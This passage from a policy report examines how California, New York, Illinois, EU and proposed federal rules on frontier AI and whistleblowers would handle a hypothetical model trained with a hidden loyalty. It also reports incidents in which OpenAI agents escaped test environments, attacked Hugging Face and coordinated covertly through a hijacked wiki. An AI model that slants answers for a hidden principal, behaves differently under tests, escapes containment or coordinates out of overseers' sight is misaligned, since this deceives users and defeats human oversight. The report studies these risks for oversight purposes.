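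The deception clause does not apply to behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. It is the only one of the four that can require a report before anyone is harmed. California's definition for employee reports is wider and also counts property damage from an unauthorised change to the weights (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Whether the deception clause covers a hidden loyalty

The example company would say that its model does not deceive its developer, because the model does what the man who runs the developer wanted. The model deceives customers, whom the deception clause does not mention.

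The attorney general could answer that the developer is the company, not its chief executive. The chief executive hid the alteration from the safety team, helped by the model's normal behaviour in that team's tests. This argument fits a rule in American agency law that a company is generally not treated as knowing what an officer knows when he acts entirely against the company's interests. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally.

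This is a reasonable reading of "developer", but the model must also use deceptive techniques to subvert the company's controls. A model that slants a few answers and is otherwise honest may not interfere with the company's monitoring. The argument would be much stronger if the engineers had trained the model to recognise the safety team's tests and behave well in them.

The argument also conflicts with the one about false statements. The attorney general would want the chief executive's knowledge to count as the company's when defeating the good-faith defence, but not when showing that the model deceived the company. A court might apply different rules to the two provisions, but the company's lawyers would point out the inconsistency.

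The reporting deadline raises the same difficulty. If the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's, the model did not deceive the company, and the company has nothing to report under this clause. If it does not count, the 15-day or 72-hour period begins only when someone else at the company finds out.

### Human oversight and control by users

Even if the model did deceive the company, the attorney general would have to show that catastrophic risk had increased. Suppose a ministry relied on a biased comparison of bids for a very large contract. If a human adviser had knowingly biased the comparison to obtain money for an associate, it might be theft by false pretences.

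The company would reply that a human was supervising, because an official read the comparison and signed the contract. The attorney general could say that this oversight was not "meaningful", because the official did not know whom the adviser was serving. The company might then point to the chief executive, who did intervene in the model's training, but he set the aim in advance and did not oversee each conversation. The attorney general has a fair case, although the phrase was probably written with autonomous agents in mind.

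The clause on evading control offers a better argument because it includes the user, so a model can obey its developer and still evade its user's control. The ministry asked for a neutral comparison, and the model pursued somebody else's interest. However, the ministry could ignore the answer or stop using the chatbot at any time. If every slanted answer counted as evasion, a chatbot that quietly favored its maker's other products would also be evading control.

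The harm in the example company's case is probably too small to meet the definitions of catastrophic risk. Overpayments of $5 million on each of 100 contracts would reach only half the $1 billion threshold, even if counted together. The safety team's statement that catastrophic risk is low might therefore be true for ordinary procurement fraud. A loyalty in a model that directs weapons or runs a power grid would fall within the definitions much more easily.

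### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois will require an outsider to examine a company's records. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The state does not license the auditors, and each developer chooses its own.

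The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to do all reading on its premises. These limits sensibly protect against theft, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare records later.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks and related duties. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and set out the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The section also bans false statements, so an auditor should check whether the company's public claims match its records. Nothing requires the auditor to test the model for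 hidden behaviour.

If the example company's framework required approval for every training run, the auditor would have a reason to inspect the training records. Suppose the company made 400 post-training runs that year and one had no recorded approval. An auditor who checked 25 at random would have about a 6% chance of picking that run. Checking all 400 by computer would find it at once, unless the engineers had forged an approval. Even if the auditor found the run, they might decide that one missing approval out of 400 was not a "material" deviation.

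Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

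State officials who ask for access to the audit report get it "with redactions", and the act gives them no right to the full version. However, another provision exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, along with auditors' notes and working papers. Legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes hold these documents, perhaps because a developer had volunteered them.

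The attorney general could probably obtain the full report through other law, for example by demanding it during a consumer protection investigation or in a lawsuit for penalties under the act. The act expressly preserves rights under existing law. But the attorney general would need a reason to investigate or sue, and the passage that would provide it might be redacted. A simple amendment could let a few cleared officials read the full report at the company's offices, as the auditor does.

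### New York's rule-making power

New York also once planned to require an audit. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* described audit obligations among the duties in the RAISE Act, but the text that replaced that version in 2026 contains no audit requirement.

New York's office can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office could plausibly require developers to report how they control changes to model weights, or how many runs went ahead without approval. Its legal basis for restoring a compulsory audit would be weaker, because its power to add requirements refers to reporting and publication.

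California's Office of Emergency Services has the narrower power to accept compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. The legislature would have to add any new duties. New York can therefore respond faster, provided its officials choose to, if the first reports prove uninformative.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The transparency reporting and incident reporting duties apply to each frontier model separately. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it need not report an incident that involves only a model below the threshold. This matters because highly capable models can now fall below it.

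According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. The state laws also count post-training, so developers can't avoid the threshold by moving work to that stage, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that many of its models fall below it anyway.

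In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that training methods new in 2026 made training roughly three times as efficient. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need 10^26, which is no longer above the threshold. Another gain of that size would bring it down to about 3.3 × 10^25, which is still above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reported by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers and considered that reasonable. The lower threshold would cover some less capable models, but the revenue test would still exempt small companies from most of the duties.

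McCandlish also wanted rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't know them before training. Computing power is easier to estimate in advance, although developers usually keep the figure secret. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking both concerns into account. Only the legislature can change them.

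According to McCandlish, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Even with a lower threshold, the incident might not have been reportable in California. The break-in caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause seems relevant. OpenAI could have argued that its agent escaped from a test environment without deceiving anyone at the company.

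### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public since.

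California has used broader powers to pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Neither the nuisance claim nor the deception claim requires a model above 10^26 operations or $1 billion in damage. The remedy could also cost OpenAI far more than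 SB 53's $1 million per violation.

California's Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published any incident figures. Its first annual report is due from January 2027 and must be anonymised and aggregated. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. If the annual report shows zero incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing reportable happened, developers failed to report it, or the models involved were below the threshold.

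## Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in law

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois depend on reports that the developer writes. Any of the example company's four engineers could correct a false report, but would risk losing a well-paid job and probably a career in a small industry. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

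A whistleblower law has to define whom it protects, what they may report and who may receive the report. Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors, job applicants and former staff. Many laws protect only reports that an employer broke the law, so they may not protect a worker in a new industry who reports a dangerous act that is still legal. A worker who goes to a newspaper when the law lists only regulators can lose all protection.

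The law also sets a standard of belief. "Good faith" usually means that the worker honestly believed the report. "Reasonable cause" is stricter, because it also requires that a reasonable person with the same information could have believed it. Neither standard requires the worker to have been right. If the employer retaliates, for example by firing or demoting the worker, the remedy may be reinstatement, back pay, damages or a fine.

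Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but its protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

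None of the laws below excuses a whistleblower's own part in the wrongdoing. That is a serious limit for the four engineers.

### Two groups of employees in California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report breaches of law. SB 53 added section 1107.1 (reproduced by FindLaw) for staff of frontier developers. The additional rights belong mainly to covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

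| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of law, including SB 53 | May report it | May report it |
| Catastrophic risk without a breach of law | No protection | May report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The attorney general or a federal authority; for breaches of law, any agency |
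| Recipients inside the company | A supervisor, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the breach | A supervisor, or a covered employee with such authority |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

Suppose a safety researcher believes that a new model could help somebody release a dangerous pathogen, even though the company has followed every rule. The researcher would be protected for warning the attorney general, but an accountant at the same company who shared that belief and gave the same warning would not.

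The accountant can still report many breaches of SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, lists them, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failure to report a critical safety incident and failure to follow the company's own safety framework. SB 53 made these illegal, so the old general law now protects any employee who reports them.

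It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee, and the courts may have to decide. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, only part of the safety team would qualify.

Neither section covers contractors, though developers often hire them to attack models in tests and to evaluate safety. LawAI suggests that a long-term contractor who works full time for one developer could argue in court that they are really an employee. Safety staff at a company that has never started to train a model above the 10^26 threshold can rely only on the general law.

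### California's anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable" process through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, this requirement does not apply to that person.

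Directors who regularly see such reports can't easily claim later that nobody told them. The monthly updates also help the employee decide whether to go to the authorities, which the employee can do before the internal process finishes.

The statute leaves the company to run the channel. LawAI warns that it might be run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or even by an executive whom a report could accuse. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report. If only covered employees can use the channel, there may be few people who could have written it.

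An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section.

### Retaliation and the $10,000 penalty

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps employees a lot, because an employer can nearly always find some fault with an employee's work.

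A judge can also issue a temporary order against the employer if there is reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law. The judge must consider whether colleagues would be afraid to speak up without the order, which stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

California can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation of its whistleblower protections, which is 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer. SB 53's other penalties go up to $1 million. LawAI concludes that the fine will not deter a large developer, although a lawsuit by the employee might.

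### Criticisms of SB 53

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Luskin (2025) made a similar complaint in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press) and expected the law's many qualifications to lead to long, expensive lawsuits.

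Luskin objects that the definition of a covered employee depends on dramatic events, such as loss of control of a model that causes a death. This partly misreads the law, which defines covered employees by their jobs and lets them report a danger before anything has happened. LawAI sees an advantage in limiting coverage to people with safety jobs, since they are likely to make better-informed reports. That is plausible for accidents, but at the example company the people with something to report are the engineers, who may not be covered.

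Both sources criticise the high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that separate deaths from one model might not count as a "single incident". An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is that large, but few people can estimate the deaths from a new technology with any confidence, so a cautious employee may keep quiet.

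The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the threshold matters. The likely damage was far below it, and an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in may have had no breach of law to report beforehand. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether such an employee would have had any protection, and SB 53 probably would have given none.

Luskin also complains that section 1107.1 permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration and does not mention back pay or damages. The section partly addresses the second complaint by preserving remedies under other California laws. LawAI says a whistleblower who wins a retaliation suit would be entitled to damages.

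Even if the law protects whistleblowers, an employee could risk a career to warn an official who has no power to act. According to LawAI, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. This problem is less serious for warnings about a hidden loyalty, which probably breaks a law.

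### Illinois

Section 20 of the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly copies most of California's text, including the definition of covered employees and the internal channel with monthly updates. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports but omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees. The act's civil penalties do not cover retaliation or failure to set up the channel, and another provision denies employees a right to sue under the act.

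Most employees in Illinois would therefore do better to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects them more broadly than the provisions written specifically for AI. It protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee only needs to act in good faith, and the danger does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The AI act also amends this general law to protect employees who report violations of the AI act in good faith.

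The AI act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption cites section 30 instead of section 20, which provides for those reports. A court would probably correct this, but an employee worried about disclosure may not want to rely on that.

### New York

A section of New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from punishing staff who took safety concerns to the company or to the attorney general. It counted contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as employees. The amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. New York therefore does not require an anonymous internal channel like California's.

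Section 740 of New York's Labor Law limits the harm done by the removal, because it still protects employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry. They may report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that such a danger can include significant harm to even one person, and it considers the New York law broader than California's in this respect and in its coverage of contractors. An employee who wins can get reinstatement, back pay and, if the employer acted wilfully, punitive damages.

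However, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. The law waives this step in several cases, including when the worker reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An engineer at the example company would have good grounds for that belief.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose model, or of an AI system that the office supervises. They may be employees, contractors, shareholders or members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

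The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people submit a report and supporting documents without giving a name. Officials can then ask questions through a secure inbox, and the whistleblower can answer anonymously. These exchanges are valuable because a first report may leave out details an official needs, such as the name of a file or the date of a training run. Customers and rival bidders have to use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves.

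Three designated staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. It has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and report the result within three months, or up to six in some cases. These details come from *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders. AIWI advised the office on the tool and could not verify that the protections work in practice.

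### The Whistleblower Directive

The tool protects the identity of the person reporting. Legal protection for that person's job comes from the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* has applied to reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026.

The Directive covers many more people than SB 53 does. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch list self-employed people, shareholders, job applicants, former workers, subcontractors and suppliers as covered. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, which matters in an industry where couples may work for the same company. Staff of an outside testing organisation would probably qualify if a developer had hired the organisation.

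The Directive covers workers of any citizenship, but only if their working relationship has a legal link to the EU. Koivula and Koch explain that it protects people who work in the EU on a foreign contract and people who work abroad on a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in California with an ordinary American contract has neither link and so, as AIWI warns, can use the AI Office's tool but gets no protection from retaliation under EU law.

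American law might not fill the gap. California protects people who report breaches of American law, so someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act to Brussels would probably not be protected. AIWI suggests that some American insiders could get protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if their company materially misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and legal advice.

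Workers may report inside the company, to an authority, or to both at once. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel run by an impartial person or department. That person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive gives workers the same protection whether they report to an EU body or a national authority, but Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the most secure route while countries adapted their laws.

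The Directive also protects some people who go public, which none of the American laws described here expressly does. Workers may go public if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an authority might be colluding with the wrongdoer. Many countries have added restrictions, so talking to a journalist first is still risky.

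If an employer punishes a worker after a report, the employer has to prove that the punishment was unrelated to the report. The worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope, not proof of a breach. Koivula and Koch note that attempts to evade the purpose of a law also count as breaches.

These protections depend on national laws, which vary in quality. In 2024 the Commission found that several countries needed to improve their rules on retaliation and on which breaches people may report. It is also unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model, the question behind the dispute over the summer incidents.

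The Code of Practice adds a promise by companies, listing signs of a healthy attitude to risk. These include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. The promise isn't limited to employees in the EU, so it could help an engineer in California. But it covers only systemic risks, not every breach of the Act, and it doesn't give individuals a right to sue.

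### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, without a threshold for computing power or revenue. They could report:

- a security failure that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology
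- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The federal bill would allow reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, supervisors and any member of Congress. SB 53 refers only to a "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress. Under the federal bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if there was no decision within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. A contract could not waive these rights or require arbitration first.

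Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. They object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because a whistleblower might have to establish both a danger and a poor response to it. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to a token measure. The bill reduces this problem by protecting anyone who reasonably believes there was such a failure, but removing the words would be simpler.

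Another gap is that the bill covers only breaches of federal law. Neither the bill nor California's law would protect a contractor in California who reports a violation of SB 53, since the bill excludes state-law violations and California's law excludes contractors. The bill also does not cover staff of outside evaluation organisations who have no contract of their own with the developer.

Double back pay may not penalize retaliation at AI companies if courts leave out equity (shares or similar rights). Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a year out of work would also be about $557,000. The doubling would only replace the lost equity, and the employer would pay nothing extra for having retaliated. Gitau and colleagues want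 the bill to explicitly count equity in back pay and to add a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which could be €50 million for the example company.

They also want protection for workers whose visas depend on their employer, and temporary court orders like those available in California. Without such an order, an employee may win their case after two years but already have had to leave the country.

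The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups outside Congress endorsed the bill in a letter to the chair of the committee responsible for it. That committee had taken no recorded action on the bill by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

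Whistleblower protections were also dropped during the negotiations over federal AI rules. The June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, included them, but the July version of FRONTIER did not. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because FRONTIER would let any member of the public report an incident to the government, yet an employee who did so could still lose their job.

### One engineer's report

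Suppose one of the example company's four engineers decides to report the alteration. The engineer has seen all three traces, and so has reasonable cause to believe that the company sells a biased adviser as a neutral one, which probably violates consumer protection law. The engineer therefore does not have to argue that a few slanted bid comparisons are a catastrophic risk, or that someone who works on post-training is a covered employee.

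| Where the engineer works and reports | Protection from retaliation | Who could act on the report | Whether the engineer must tell the company first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, to American officials | Yes, for a breach of law | State attorney general or the FTC | No |
| Illinois | Yes, on a good-faith belief | State attorney general or the FTC | No |
| New York | Yes, even for an individual contractor | State attorney general or the FTC | Normally, but not if evidence might disappear |
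| European Union | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | AI Office or a national authority | No |
| California, to the AI Office only | Probably none | AI Office | No |
| Anywhere in the United States, if the federal bill passes | Yes, for a breach of federal law | The FTC, or a committee of Congress with subpoena power | No |

Who receives a whistleblower's report matters as much as how the whistleblower is protected, because recipients have different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services could receive the report but couldn't demand the training record, whereas the attorney general could demand it and could also sue. The EU's AI Office could ask for the list of training runs or inspect the company's EU premises.

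The engineer should be careful about taking documents. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. The Act doesn't excuse every way of getting the documents, and the federal bill would protect only "lawful" acts. Koivula and Koch warn that improperly removing or deleting files can undermine a whistleblower's protection. It may be safer to tell officials the file's name and location and let them demand it.

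However, if officials demanded the file by name, the chief executive would know that one of four people had talked. They can protect their source by asking for every post-training run and its data files, as they might in a routine inquiry. This broader request makes it easier for the company to leave something out, but officials who already know about the run will notice if it is missing.

If the company fired the engineer, it could argue in court that it did so because they had secretly altered the model, which sounds like a legitimate reason. But if the other three engineers kept their jobs and the chief executive had ordered the work, the company would struggle to prove that it would have fired the engineer even without the report. The engineer might still face prosecution or a lawsuit from a losing bidder, so they should speak to their own lawyer before speaking to anyone else.

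The internal channel is the riskiest option. If the engineer in California uses it to describe the run and the file but is too frightened to name the chief executive, the report contains no allegation against the chief executive. The company may therefore include him when it shares reports with its officers. He would know that the author was one of the four, and he could delete the messages the same day.

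If the engineer's report names a director, the company does not have to share it with him, and the other directors should see it by the next quarterly update, which could be almost three months away. But whoever runs the channel may work for him, and section 1107.1 does not expressly forbid that person from telling him about the report. The EU's requirement of an impartial and confidential channel is stronger as written, but it also depends on someone inside the company being willing to investigate a superior.

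Reporting internally still has one advantage. Most of the example company's staff are honest, and someone on the safety team with access to the training system could find and preserve the record within an hour. That person would also become a second witness who took no part in the alteration and could go to the attorney general without confessing to anything.

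## What insiders and outside testers have uncovered in practice

Most of the laws protecting AI whistleblowers are too new to have a track record. Staff at AI companies have spoken out anyway since 2024, mostly to journalists and the public. No publicly known disclosure has exposed a hidden loyalty, so evidence on whether someone would report one has to come partly from other industries.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

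Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it could lose all their vested (already earned) equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Vox published these terms on 17 May (quoted in Willison, 2024).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to cancel vested equity. Vox then obtained hundreds of internal documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed some that contained the threat. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

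OpenAI backed down within six days of the first article. Leaked contracts are easy to understand and hard to dispute, and the company could solve the problem by changing its paperwork. A leaked training record would need much more explanation.

In a letter of 1 July written on their behalf, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC chair to act against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. The letter referred to a formal complaint about OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblowers also gave a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. Those records would have shown whether the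 company had refused permission. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements, but Grassley later sponsored the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### The "right to warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

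- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- set up an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not punish people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. The only current employee who signed by name worked at Google DeepMind.

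The letter contained few facts that outsiders could check. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that one organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, made the only specific complaint in an accompanying news article, where he said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. But it is a little unfair to fault the signatories for saying so little when they were asking for permission to speak. The letter probably influenced later legislation more than it informed anyone about what the companies were doing.

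### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of concerns about the company's governance, leadership and safety culture. According to Nolan (2025), it drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. Compilations like this can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single articles, although most of the material was already public.

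Several safety researchers then resigned publicly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that some left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week of each other in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. Members of Congress quickly responded by calling for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). A week later, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify in October while the council considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

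In November more than two dozen people, including staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

These warnings were about the direction of the whole industry, and an insider can give one without handing over any documents. Reporting a hidden loyalty is harder on the engineer, who would have to accuse a named superior of a particular act and tell officials where to find the proof.

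### The October firings at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Press reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

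Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, while the company was still writing its policies for that work. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox after the IT department failed to remove her access, and says she reported this within minutes.

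Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because nobody has published what the researchers shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI believes existing law protects Californians who tell the government or their own company, but not those who tell private third parties. Bullock thinks that is probably how it should be. A company needs some control over what its staff pass to outsiders, since a safety organisation can leak too. But Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, point out that OpenAI had promised outside evaluators more access only weeks earlier, and that Altman had called "employee-like access" for them a great idea. Evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations with staff, and those conversations will become rarer if staff can't tell which ones might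 get them fired.

Korbak and colleagues fear this effect on the people who remain. It is plausible, but nobody has measured it. A safer recipient was available that same week, when California served OpenAI with a subpoena and news broke that the FTC had begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What outsiders noticed first

Outsiders, not employees, revealed the best-known incidents of 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping from their test environment.

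Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on DseWiki, the hijacked German programming wiki. The agents had apparently used the site to coordinate with one another in May and June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the edits went undetected until late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, according to Nolan.

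Victims of a break-in can find traces of it on their own computers, but a ministry that receives a slanted comparison of bids sees only an ordinary-looking answer.

xAI's chatbot Grok provides the nearest public parallel to a hidden loyalty. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot reads before each conversation, told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts.

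Users found the February instruction through ordinary accounts, because it was written in plain English and Grok would repeat it. This method would not reveal a bias instilled by training, which leaves no written instruction for the model to repeat. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should check its makers' views, and changed the prompt. If that is true, a model can act as if loyal to its owner without anyone having ordered it, and an investigator who finds a bias toward a chief executive should not assume that the executive asked for it.

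### Whether staff know and trust their reporting channels

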